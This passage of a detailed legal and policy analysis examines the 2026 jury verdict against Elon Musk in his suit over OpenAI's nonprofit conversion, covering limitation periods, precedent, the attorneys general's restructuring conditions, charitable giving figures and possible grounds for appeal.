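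If Savitt is right, Toberoff's formula is not new. Many nonprofits own businesses, and Musk testified that a capped-profit subsidiary did not violate the nonprofit's goal. But the company's need for capital would not reassure a donor worried by Musk's warning, who would want to know whether a charity can take money for one purpose, move most of its assets into a company and let insiders keep much of the gain.

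OpenAI could have answered Musk's claim about precedent more directly with its argument from the trial that his donations came with no strings attached, as The Decoder put it. If that is true, OpenAI broke no promise to him, and donors who do put conditions on their gifts have little to fear from his defeat. But the argument depends on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, which the jurors did not decide, so OpenAI cannot claim that the verdict confirmed it.

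### OpenAI's claims about its mission and its rival

OpenAI's main message on 18 May was that Musk had sued to hurt a competitor. Sam Singer, an OpenAI spokesman, called the verdict a "tremendous victory" outside the courthouse, Jamali and Hays reported. He said the lawsuit was "nothing but an effort by Mr Musk to slow down a competitor", and that the verdict was also a victory for the justice system. Savitt called the lawsuit "an after-the-fact contrivance", in Reuters' report, and told the press that the jurors had "kicked it exactly where it belongs, which is to the side". According to Mekelburg and colleagues, he also said the verdict confirmed that the case was "a hypocrite's hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

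Good circumstantial evidence supports a competitive motive. Musk had bid for the nonprofit's assets and founded a rival company, xAI, which has its own lawsuits against OpenAI over trade secrets and competition. Testimony also supported the accusation of hypocrisy. Altman, for example, recalled the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk answering that "maybe it should pass to my children".

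However, Musk had given up any payment to himself before the trial, though orders removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its restructuring would still have helped xAI a great deal. The jurors did not rule on any of this. The only question on the verdict form related to his conduct as a competitor was about unclean hands, and they did not reach it. A competitor can have a valid claim, so even proof of a competitive motive would not show that OpenAI had kept its promises.

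Savitt and his colleagues nevertheless treated the result as vindicating the company's mission. On the day of the verdict, he said OpenAI would continue to work on "safe AI for the benefit of all humanity". In the American Lawyer interview, he said they had managed "not only to win the case, but to win the narrative", by which he meant that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had built "the only mission driven AI company" and were still committed to it. Eddy said her clients had been "falsely accused" of betraying that mission.

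Earlier in the same interview, Savitt had objected that Musk tried to turn the case into "a referendum on OpenAI's adherence to its mission", which he said Musk had no standing to do. But Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. More importantly, if the trial was not a referendum on the mission, OpenAI's win does not show that it adhered to that mission. Local News Matters noted that Savitt's clients were happy with the decision even though it left open whether they had stayed true to the mission.

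OpenAI also probably did not win over the public. Several witnesses, including two former board members, had called Altman a liar or questioned his honesty. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but now had "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on the public record.

Microsoft said much less, and its statement fits the verdict better. In two sentences, which GeekWire published in full, the company said that the facts and the timeline "have long been clear", welcomed the jury's decision "to dismiss these claims as untimely", and said it remained committed to its work with OpenAI. It made no claim about OpenAI's mission or Musk's motives. The statement was inaccurate on one point, because the jurors had not reached the claim against Microsoft, which the judge dismissed. Russell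 Cohen, who led Microsoft's defence, later told The American Lawyer that his team had been there "to win the verdict, not the news cycle".

The reports of 18 May include no reaction from Altman or Brockman themselves. Both had reason to let lawyers speak for them, since OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing that Reuters said could value it at $1 trillion, and Musk's competition claims against the company were still pending before the same judge.

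Musk kept attacking Altman and Brockman by name. On 29 August, the Russian technology site iXBT covered his response to a break between OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *«Мне совершенно всё равно. Альтман и Брокман — не заслуживающие доверия мерзавцы»* (Jin, 2026) reports that he said he did not care at all, called both men untrustworthy scoundrels, and again accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the company's original idea.

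## Does the ruling let nonprofits become for-profits and harm giving?

Musk claims that the ruling lets other charities do what OpenAI did, and he predicts that Americans will give less as a result. The legal claim is mostly wrong, because the ruling doesn't bind other courts and California's attorney general can still sue over the same events. Nothing so far supports the prediction, although the available figures would reveal a drop in giving only if it were very large.

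### What the ruling binds

A binding precedent is a decision that later courts must follow. In the United States, appeals courts set binding precedents and trial courts do not. Gonzalez Rogers is a trial judge, so no other judge has to follow her decision, even in the same courthouse. The jurors' finding has even less effect on other cases, because they gave no reasons and decided what one donor knew and when. A donor to another charity would have seen different emails and announcements, and a court would have to examine those separately. Neither the jurors nor the judge found that OpenAI's conversion was lawful.

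Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors early in his opening statement that their decision could set an important precedent. If they did not hold OpenAI liable, he argued, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money. But a jury cannot make law, and this one stopped before reaching the question of liability.

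The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the verdict a practical precedent, "even if a narrow one", and notes that it left open whether donors to nonprofit AI labs can challenge a conversion. No appeals court has answered that question in this case, but Gonzalez Rogers answered it in January in favour of donors who create a charitable trust. Her written reasons, which lawyers can cite in other cases, are the part of the case most likely to influence other judges, and they make it easier for donors to sue.

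The Ninth Circuit could set a binding precedent on appeal. Its published opinions bind its own later panels and the federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. But the court decides most appeals in unpublished memoranda, which do not bind later courts. Musk's claims also rest on California law, on which the California Supreme Court is the final authority, so state courts would not have to follow a federal court's reading of it.

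Even so, a published opinion could do some of what Musk fears. If the Ninth Circuit held that a donor's time to sue starts at the first public sign of trouble, even if the charity's leaders then reassured him, federal judges across the West would have to apply that rule to other donors. An opinion that Musk had no right to sue at all would affect even more donors. The court can issue either opinion only if somebody appeals, so Musk's own appeal creates this risk. If he had accepted the dismissal, the case would have left no binding precedent about charities.

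### How a short deadline could reward a conversion

A better version of Musk's charge is about the incentive the deadline creates. A charity can turn into a business in steps that each look modest. The time limit for suing starts once a donor has reason to suspect a wrong, which may be long before he could prove one or would want to sue.

In OpenAI's case, if a donor had reason to suspect a breach of trust in March 2019, when the company announced its for-profit subsidiary, the three years to sue ended in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. There was little profit to recover then, and suing a struggling research lab would have looked premature, if not spiteful. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion four years after the deadline.

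Because the discovery rule protects donors from hidden wrongs, a dishonest founder would be safest disclosing just enough to start the limitations period while making the news sound harmless. Musk says roughly this happened to him, and his evidence about the undisclosed size of the profit cap lends his complaint some support.

There are still good reasons for the deadline. Without one, a donor could wait to see whether a venture succeeded and sue only if it did. The deadline also protects employees and investors who commit years of work and billions of dollars to a structure that nobody has challenged. And it encourages early lawsuits, which protect a charity better than late ones. In 2019 a court could have stopped the transfer of OpenAI's staff and intellectual property before anyone had built much on it, whereas by 2026 Musk was asking a judge to take apart one of the most valuable companies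 in the world.

Other critics had warned before the verdict that other startups could copy OpenAI. In December 2024 Meta, which competes with OpenAI, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the conversion could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". Meta argued that startups could enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money, as The Markup (2025) summarized it. In October 2025, after Bonta had agreed not to oppose the restructuring, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the deal could set a precedent for startups to evade taxes, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

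Both were worried about what state officials would allow, which seems the right concern. A founder who wants to copy OpenAI will care much more about the terms on which two attorneys general allowed the restructuring than about when Elon Musk read a term sheet.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Under *Government Code section 12591*, no court can modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

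Because OpenAI incorporated in Delaware, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people its nonprofit exists to serve. Those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A charity's directors can usually also sue, but former directors are in a weaker position. Musk and Shivon Zilis, then his co-plaintiff, had accused OpenAI's directors of approving a deal in which they had a financial interest. Gonzalez Rogers threw out that claim in March 2025 because neither was still involved in OpenAI, Meyer reported. The law traditionally keeps most donors out of court, partly because a charity with thousands of donors could otherwise face lawsuits from many people who disagree about how to run it.

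The attorney general also has much more time to sue than Musk had. California Legislature's *Government Code section 12596* allows ten years from when the claim accrues for a lawsuit to enforce a charitable trust, or to recover charitable property "or the proceeds thereof", from a charity, its directors and officers, or anyone else who holds the property in trust. The same period applies to claims against people who aid and abet certain breaches. That rule goes back to a California Legislature (2015) bill that proposed the longer period for claims against those who help a nonprofit's directors or officers break their duties.

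The difference is large when applied to OpenAI. This table assumes that each claim accrued on the date of the event:

| Event | A donor's three years end | The attorney general's ten years end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft obtains its exclusive licence, September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2030 |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |

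California could therefore still sue over every step Musk complained about, including those he sued over too late, so his "free license" is wrong as a description of California law. The finding about his delay does not bind the state, because it was not a party to his case. Meyer reported that a court could also hold directors personally liable for pushing through an unlawful conversion.

The claim is closer to the truth about what donors can count on in practice. The attorney general decides whether to act within those ten years, and a donor who thinks the state is being too lenient can do little about it, as Musk found in April 2025.

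### California's refusal to join Musk

Musk had asked the California attorney general's office to sue OpenAI and Altman on behalf of the people of the state. The office refused in a letter signed by Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The office said that Musk had not shown that joining his lawsuit would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had bid for OpenAI two months before the refusal.

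Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged. MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025) reported that his lawyers also told Gonzalez Rogers they would ask for reconsideration and might then challenge the refusal in state court.

California had its own review of the conversion under way, so its refusal does not mean that it thought OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had also urged Bonta at least twice in 2024 to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. The state may have preferred to negotiate alone rather than alongside the owner of a rival company.

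But the decision left Musk as the only person pressing the charitable trust claim in court, and he sued too late. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), law academics Ian Murray (University of Western Australia) and Alexandra Andhov (University of Auckland) write that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern nonprofits. Musk's wealth strengthens their point, because he could afford a lawsuit that almost no other donor could and still did not get a ruling on whether anyone had broken a trust.

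### The conditions on the 2025 restructuring

The two attorneys general won more concessions from OpenAI than Musk did. OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business. Meyer reported in March 2025 that Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, thought states might challenge that plan because a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. OpenAI dropped the plan later that year after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. It proposed instead that the nonprofit keep control of a new public benefit corporation.

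Jennings and Bonta then spent months negotiating the terms. Delaware issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI dated the day before. The main conditions were:

| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The same, for as long as the Foundation keeps its special "Class N" shares |
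| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The same, and OpenAI will continue measures to reduce risks to teenagers |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, sit outside the company's board | The same |
| Foundation's access | The company's research, products and employees | The same, with services free of charge |
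| Notice to the state | Advance notice of significant governance changes | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of California |
| Reporting | No regular reports listed | A public report on the mission every year, and regular meetings with the attorney general's office |

Some of these terms are strong as written. The safety committee can stop the release of an AI model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told CalMatters that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that much would depend on who sat on it and how far the two boards overlapped.

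The main weakness is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of mission-driven organizations at Tufts University, said after the verdict that the two boards had the same members with one exception. "How can the board oversee itself?" he asked in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*. The conditions gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Even then, most of the people who supervise the company for the charity can also run it. California requires those who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict of interest. The Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the Class N shares, so the charity's control over the company depends on the company's own directors not voting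 it away.

Ebrahim also objects to OpenAI's current mission statement. The earlier one promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate a financial return. The current one drops both "safely" and the words about money, which he thinks makes the mission meaningless. That goes a little far, because the states protected safety in another way, by barring the company's directors from weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions. His point about money is harder to answer, since the directors may still consider profit in all other decisions.

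The attorneys general disclosed little about whether the Foundation got a fair price. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but her announcement does not include its conclusions. California's agreement depended on OpenAI's assurance that the restructuring was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Ebrahim wants both offices to publish their reasoning, and it is hard to see a good argument against that. Donors would learn more from it than from the trial about what a charity must receive when it hands over its business.

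The memorandum also leaves California some room to act. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring provided that OpenAI's information was complete and accurate, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Under another clause, the agreement does not decide either side's rights over any other transaction or lawsuit. California therefore still seems legally able to sue over the years before 2025, but it is unlikely to do so because it recently agreed to the structure that grew out of those years.

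### An earlier conversion

American nonprofits were converting into for-profits long before OpenAI existed. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters. The principle was that the public should keep the value a charity had built up, even if its business passed to private owners.

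Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted Bonta to follow that example and make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. What he accepted looks better than Blue Cross in one way and worse in others:

- The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, more than forty times the Blue Cross gift, or roughly twenty times after inflation.
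- As a share of the business it was only 26%. Ebrahim calls this low and "far below" what nonprofits kept in some earlier conversions.
- The coalition wanted a charity independent of OpenAI, while the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company.

The percentages are hard to compare because OpenAI had been selling investors rights to its future profits since 2019, so the nonprofit no longer had the whole business to keep. Musk wanted the court to decide whether OpenAI should have sold those rights on such terms. The Foundation's position also has some merit, since an independent charity with a large block of shares could spend heavily on good causes but would have no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

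Orson Aguilar, whose organization LatinoProsperity belongs to the coalition, was not persuaded. He told CalMatters that even after the deal, the nonprofit still operated under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee.

The comparison with Blue Cross is little evidence of how donors would react, because a health insurer is funded by its customers' premiums and few people would have felt that Blue Cross had misused their gifts. But it does show that nonprofits have been able to convert for decades, on terms that regulators set case by case. If the OpenAI deal weakened those terms, it did so in October 2025, seven months before the verdict.

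### What the giving figures show

No published data show any effect of the verdict on charitable giving. The fullest figures cover 2025, before the trial. Americans gave $617.2 billion that year, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, an annual estimate by researchers at Indiana University. That was 5.7% more than in 2024, or 3.0% more after inflation. It was the highest total ever in current dollars and the second highest when adjusted for inflation.

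Those figures predate the May 2026 ruling, so they can't show its effect on giving. But they cover a year in which Musk publicly accused OpenAI of stealing a charity and OpenAI completed its restructuring. If such stories frightened donors in general, the figures might show some sign of it. Individuals gave 1.4% more after inflation, bequests rose 16.6%, and the only large fall was in gifts to foundations, which had reached a record in current dollars the year before.

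Less complete figures exist for 2026:

- In the first quarter, before the verdict, donations rose 4.3% on a year earlier while the number of donors fell 0.8%, according to The NonProfit Times' *Fewer Donors, More Dollars, New Methodology At FEP*.
- On 1 December, more than six months after the verdict, Americans gave an estimated $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday, an annual day of donations. That was 9% more than in 2025, and almost 20 million people gave money, a rise of 4%, as Altoona Mirror's *Americans gave $4.4B on Tuesday* (2026) reported.

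GivingTuesday (2026), the nonprofit that organizes the day and makes the estimate, also counted a record 43 million participants, including people who helped without giving money. The day accounts for less than 1% of a year's giving, and people who respond to a national appeal may differ from those who make large donations to research labs. Still, the public would hardly have set a record if *Musk v. Altman* had made it lose faith in charities.

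The full figures for 2026 will not show whether the ruling harmed giving either, because too many other things affect it. Jon Bergdoll, who works on the Giving USA estimates, said the stock market had become "a larger and larger predictor of giving" (Childress, 2026, *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025*). Consumer sentiment fell in 2025 to its lowest annual level on record (Fortune, 2026), and Bergdoll's team thinks that may have held back giving by some households. Tax changes that took effect at the start of 2026 will probably reduce giving by wealthy people, according to eJewishPhilanthropy.

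Individuals' share of donated dollars fell from 80% in 1985 to 64% in 2025, Childress reported, and the number of donors was already falling before the trial began. If fewer people gave in 2026, that by itself would not be evidence for Musk's claim.

All the donations OpenAI received in its early years equal about 0.02% of what Americans gave in 2025. The donors with most reason to worry about Musk's experience are those who give large sums to young nonprofits whose research might one day be worth billions. If they all stopped giving, the national total would barely change. The figures are therefore evidence against Musk's claim about "all charitable giving in America", but they can't rule out that the ruling discourages gifts like his own.

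Evidence for that narrower effect would have to come from the people and groups involved, such as donors, nonprofit labs that lost a promised gift, or founders who chose a different structure because of the case. Musk and his lawyers have not cited any.

### What a written agreement would have changed

Careful donors can put their conditions in writing instead of giving less. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, treats the case mainly as one about donor intent, meaning the purpose for which a donor gives. Its article *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* explains that such disputes usually involve a written gift agreement, in which the donor states what the money is for and the charity accepts. Musk had no such agreement, and Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* gives this as the reason the judge doubted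 early on that a trust existed.

An agreement could have stated that OpenAI must remain a nonprofit and publish its research, which would have removed most of the argument over whether Musk's gifts carried conditions. It could have required OpenAI to tell him before it moved assets into a company, leaving less doubt about what he knew and when. It could also have provided for the money to go to another charity if OpenAI broke the terms.

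It might even have made his suit timely, because California generally allows four years to sue over a breach of a written contract. If that period had started with his tweet of September 2020, it would have ended in September 2024, a month after he filed. If it had started with the subsidiary in March 2019, he would still have filed about seventeen months late.

The Roundtable warns that courts do not always treat these agreements as binding contracts, and that donors do not always have the right to sue to enforce them. It has promoted a model bill in several states that would give donors that right. Such a law would do more for donors than a trial victory for Musk would have, because the verdict would have bound only the parties to the case.

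The Roundtable is less reliable on what the verdict left open. Among the questions it says the deadline left unanswered is whether Musk had found a new way to establish donor intent, through an implied contract among a charity's founders. But Musk had dropped his implied contract claim before the trial, so the jurors would not have decided it even if he had sued in time. The Roundtable also raises a legitimate question about how donors will respond over the years to nonprofits that control large companies, and unlike Musk, it does not predict the answer.

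### Would a win for Musk have been better for charities?

Ebrahim comes closest to taking Musk's side. He said the underlying issue "has merit, even if Musk is not an ideal messenger", because resources meant for the public should not simply pass into private hands. But he thinks a nonprofit can legitimately bring in private capital, with proper safeguards, when donations will not pay for its mission. He criticizes OpenAI and the two attorneys general for how little the public has learned about what it received in return. He does not argue that the verdict will reduce giving.

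Murray and Andhov do not predict a fall in giving either. They describe the result as "about timing, not purpose", and see no prospect for now of a legal answer to whether OpenAI serves humanity or its shareholders. They are more critical of the restructuring than of the court. In their view, the Foundation formally controls the company, but OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

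Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School was the most sceptical of Musk's position, though she spoke a year before the trial. She compared a donor to a parent, who cannot control whether a grown child chooses "a career in social justice or investment banking". The comparison favours charities a bit too much, since a child, unlike a charity, has not promised to use the money for a stated purpose. But it explains why lawyers hesitate to give donors a veto. Charities have to change as circumstances do, and a donor's old emails may be a poor guide to what would now serve the public.

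None of these scholars argued that a win for Musk would have harmed charitable giving, but there is a reasonable case that it would have. If emails and conversations among founders could readily create a trust, many charities would have to worry about what their leaders once wrote to a large donor, and a cautious charity might refuse money from anyone likely to sue. Unwinding the restructuring could also have put the states' conditions in doubt. The Next Web noted that it would have made it uncertain whether California could still enforce the safety terms Bonta had obtained.

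A loss on the merits might have hurt donors more than this loss on timing. If the jurors had found that Musk's gifts carried no conditions, despite the emails and OpenAI's founding documents, other charities could have cited that finding when donors complained, even though it would not have bound any court. Because the verdict was about timing, it gave charities no such finding to cite.

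## The grounds for an appeal and the obstacles to it

Musk's lawyers announced an appeal without saying what they would argue. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* predicted a challenge to both the finding on timing and the dismissal, which would cover almost the whole decision. In an email to the Daily Journal, Molo called the evidence of a breach "quite strong", but that is not a claim of legal error.

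The closest thing to a stated ground is Musk's argument at trial that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. Outside commentators have suggested two others. Subburam thinks Musk may argue that OpenAI's reassurances excuse his delay. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable claimant should have known of the wrong. General rules of California and federal law offer several more grounds, but Musk's side had not publicly adopted any of them when it announced the appeal.

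### Questions of law and questions of fact

An appeals court does not hear witnesses or retry a case. How much it defers to the trial judge, known as the standard of review, depends on the kind of question. The Ninth Circuit decides questions of law afresh, so Gonzalez Rogers's reading of California law would carry no special weight. It overturns a judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong. The US Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that when the evidence permits two views, a judge's choice between them cannot be clearly wrong.

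Altman's text message reassuring Musk after the September 2020 tweet shows why the difference matters. Suppose all three appeals judges think the message would have stopped a reasonable donor from worrying. If the question is one of fact, they must still uphold the finding against Musk, because a sensible judge could think that a donor who already distrusted Altman should have checked. But if Gonzalez Rogers had decided that a reassurance can never excuse a delay once a donor is suspicious, that would be a ruling on the law. The appeals judges could reject that ruling and overturn her finding because she had used the wrong test.

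Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, relayed a Reuters report that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult because whether the time to sue had run out was a factual issue. DW reported the same warning. She had taken this view twice before the trial, when it helped Musk. He avoided summary judgment by arguing that the facts about his knowledge were in dispute, so it would be awkward for him to argue now that they weren't.

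Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, was even more discouraging. According to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, he told the Wall Street Journal that people can very rarely appeal rulings on time limits because the rule is usually clear. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a losing party can appeal a ruling on a deadline like any other, and the length of a limitation period is much clearer than when it starts. But an appeal would probably fail if it only disputed what Musk should have known, so he needs to show that the judge got the law wrong.

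### Whether a new claim arose in 2023

His best chance of doing so is probably a rule called continuing accrual. The leading case is *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision. The owner of a copying business leased machines from Canon and paid for each copy. By 2002 he had noticed that Canon was charging him for test copies made by its technicians, but he did not sue until 2008, and the time limit was four years. The lower courts threw out his claim. The Supreme Court revived it because each improper bill was a new wrong that started its own four-year period. He could recover only for bills from the four years before he sued.

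In her January ruling (text on FindLaw), Gonzalez Rogers cited *Aryeh* only for the ordinary accrual rule and the discovery rule. If continuing accrual applied, what Musk knew in 2019 or 2020 would not defeat a claim over the 2023 investment, since nobody can discover a breach before it happens. Microsoft made that investment about 19 months before Musk sued OpenAI and 22 months before he added Microsoft to the case, so all three claims would be in time as far as they concerned that deal.

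The deal had its own terms. Microsoft invested through a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and the parties amended their technology agreement again to give Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. The cap on Microsoft's returns from the new money would rise over time, doubling about four years after 2025. Musk also complained of gains by insiders. Besides Brockman's stake of about $30 billion, Piedmont Exedra lists $7 billion in equity for Ilya Sutskever. Musk's lawyers told the jurors that Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, Law360 reported. Musk could argue that each of these transactions was a separate breach with its own date.

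OpenAI will likely reply that continuing accrual requires separate breaches of a recurring duty, and that a single old wrong does not become new because its effects grow. Canon sent a bill every month, while OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and then raised more money through it. In the 2023 deal, as in those of 2019 and 2021, Microsoft invested and received capped profits and rights to technology. The Daily Journal says the 2023 investment removed the profit caps, which would make it different in kind, but the January ruling describes a higher cap that grew, which looks more like a difference of degree.

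Musk has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least in principle. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop took over and sold the Picassos. If that museum wrongly sold one painting in 2019 and another in 2023, a donor who ignored the first sale would not obviously lose the right to object to the second.

However, appeals courts usually refuse to consider an argument that a party did not make to the trial judge. At trial, Musk argued that a single breach became complete in 2023. Continuing accrual instead treats the events as several breaches, some too old to sue over. If his lawyers did not ask Gonzalez Rogers to apply that doctrine, they probably cannot raise it on appeal.

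It would also shrink the case, because Musk, like the owner of the copying business, could recover only for breaches inside the limitation period. That would exclude the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's staff and intellectual property, the event that best fits his charge of stealing a charity.

### The rule about open repudiation

An older principle of trust law could help Musk more. Traditionally, the limitations period for a claim by the beneficiary of an express trust does not start until the trustee openly repudiates the trust, by making clear that it no longer accepts its duties, and the beneficiary learns of this. The rule exists so that beneficiaries can assume a trustee is doing its job and need not sue at every sign of trouble.

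OpenAI has never announced that it rejects its mission. When it created the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, it said the new company would put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". It did not renounce the mission in January 2023 either. The restructuring of October 2025 comes closest to a repudiation, because it left the nonprofit with 26% of the business, but OpenAI still says that the OpenAI Foundation controls the company for the benefit of humanity. On a strict reading of the rule, the limitation period might not yet have started when Musk sued.

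The three approaches give different results for the main events:

| Event | One wrong that Musk should have suspected by 2020 | Continuing accrual | Open repudiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | Too late | Too late | Time probably did not start, because OpenAI still professed its mission |
| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023 | Too late, as part of the same wrong | In time, but only for this deal | In time, whether or not the deal was a repudiation |
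| Restructuring, October 2025 | Too late, as part of the same wrong | In time | In time, and the clearest case of the three |

Musk would have trouble using the date of the 2025 restructuring in this appeal. His last complaint dates from May 2025, five months before the restructuring closed, so he would probably have to add the later events to it. He could try to sue separately over them, though OpenAI would answer that the dismissal already covers the dispute.

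The repudiation rule itself presents larger difficulties. It protects beneficiaries, but Musk is a donor. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are the public, whom the attorneys general represent. A court might accept that a donor can enforce a charitable trust and still hold him to an ordinary deadline.

California has also partly replaced the old rule by statute. Under section 16460 of its Probate Code, a beneficiary generally has three years to sue after receiving a written report that adequately discloses a claim against the trustee. Without such a report, the three years run from when the beneficiary discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the subject of the claim. The section may not directly govern a nonprofit corporation like OpenAI, but it weakens the argument that the period for suing should not begin until a trustee openly gives up its duties. Its test for cases without a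 report is close to the one the jurors applied when they found against Musk.

### Reassurances and pausing the clock

Tolling pauses a limitation period that has already started, often because the defendant concealed the wrong. Subburam's argument from OpenAI's reassurances can support tolling, although he treats it mainly as part of the discovery rule. He used an AI drafting tool to write a motion for each side and thought that both "read strong", which is weak evidence that either would succeed. He also cites the judge's finding of a factual dispute over whether Musk reasonably relied on what Altman and Brockman told him, but she was discussing an element of fraud, and Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial.

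The reassurances could still matter, because California courts generally expect less vigilance from people dealing with a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act loyally towards them. In her January ruling, the judge wrote that OpenAI's alleged fiduciary duty to Musk came from the charitable trust. But the verdict form put timing first, so the jurors never decided whether there was a trust. Musk could argue that they could not judge his diligence properly without knowing whether he was entitled to rely on OpenAI's leaders as fiduciaries. This argument would shift the dispute from his state of mind to the order of the questions on the form.

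OpenAI has a good reply, because a more forgiving standard protects people who trust their fiduciary, and Musk had publicly accused OpenAI of being "captured" by Microsoft. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI cited *Vera v. REL-BC* (2021), a California appeals decision under which "actual knowledge is not necessary" for the time limit to start running. It starts once the claimant learns facts that "should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". The claimant in *Vera* alleged fraud, a claim based entirely on deception, and still lost for suing too late.

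Courts sometimes also pause the limitations period while a claimant pursues the same dispute elsewhere. Musk's state lawsuit was pending for 103 days, from 29 February to 11 June 2024, but pausing the period for that time would make little difference. If his trust claim accrued in 2019 or 2020, the three years had run out before he filed the state suit, and a court can't pause a period that has ended. Even if the claim accrued on the last day of March 2021, the month of Microsoft's second investment, the extra 103 days would have extended the deadline only to 12 July 2024, and he sued on 5 August. Courts may also be reluctant to pause the period for a lawsuit that the claimant chose to withdraw.

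### The jury instructions and the verdict form

Under the instructions Subburam quotes, the jurors had to decide when Musk discovered, or should have suspected, "the claimed harm". Musk could object that this wording treats several events as a single harm and so rules out continuing accrual. He could also object that the verdict form did not require the jurors to identify the event that should have alerted him, so they may have relied on the 2017 emails alone.

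Federal rules generally require a lawyer to object to an instruction before the jurors receive it. If the lawyer doesn't, an appeals court will correct only a plain and serious error. This jury was also advisory, so the decision under appeal is the judge's, and a badly worded instruction matters only if she made the same mistake herself. The instruction could still help show that she did, since a judge is likely to apply the law as she has just explained it to a jury.

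Musk's consent in April to an advisory jury on all counts also makes it very difficult for him to seek a new trial on the ground that the jury lacked the final word, despite his post on X about a fig leaf. A party to a federal lawsuit has a constitutional right to a binding jury on some kinds of claim, and unjust enrichment can be one of them, depending on what the claimant asks for. By agreeing to an advisory jury, Musk almost certainly gave up any such right. He can still challenge the judge's view of accrual, because he consented only to the procedure.

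The claim against Microsoft failed only because the main claim did. Its dismissal raises the separate legal question of whether a company can be liable for helping with a breach that the claimant sued over too late. An appeals court would decide that question afresh.

Winning on this point might not help Musk much, because Microsoft would again rely on his tweet. To overcome that, he would probably also have to win on continuing accrual, so that the 2023 investment counted as a separate act of assistance.

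### The evidence the judge kept out

Gonzalez Rogers limited what the jurors heard about the dangers of AI. She did not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher who was ready to testify about the technology's risks, tell them that it might cause human extinction. She thought this would be prejudicial and did not allow the word "extinction", according to Local News Matters. She also refused to let the lawyers respond to several jurors' questions about AI safety, Law360 reported. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

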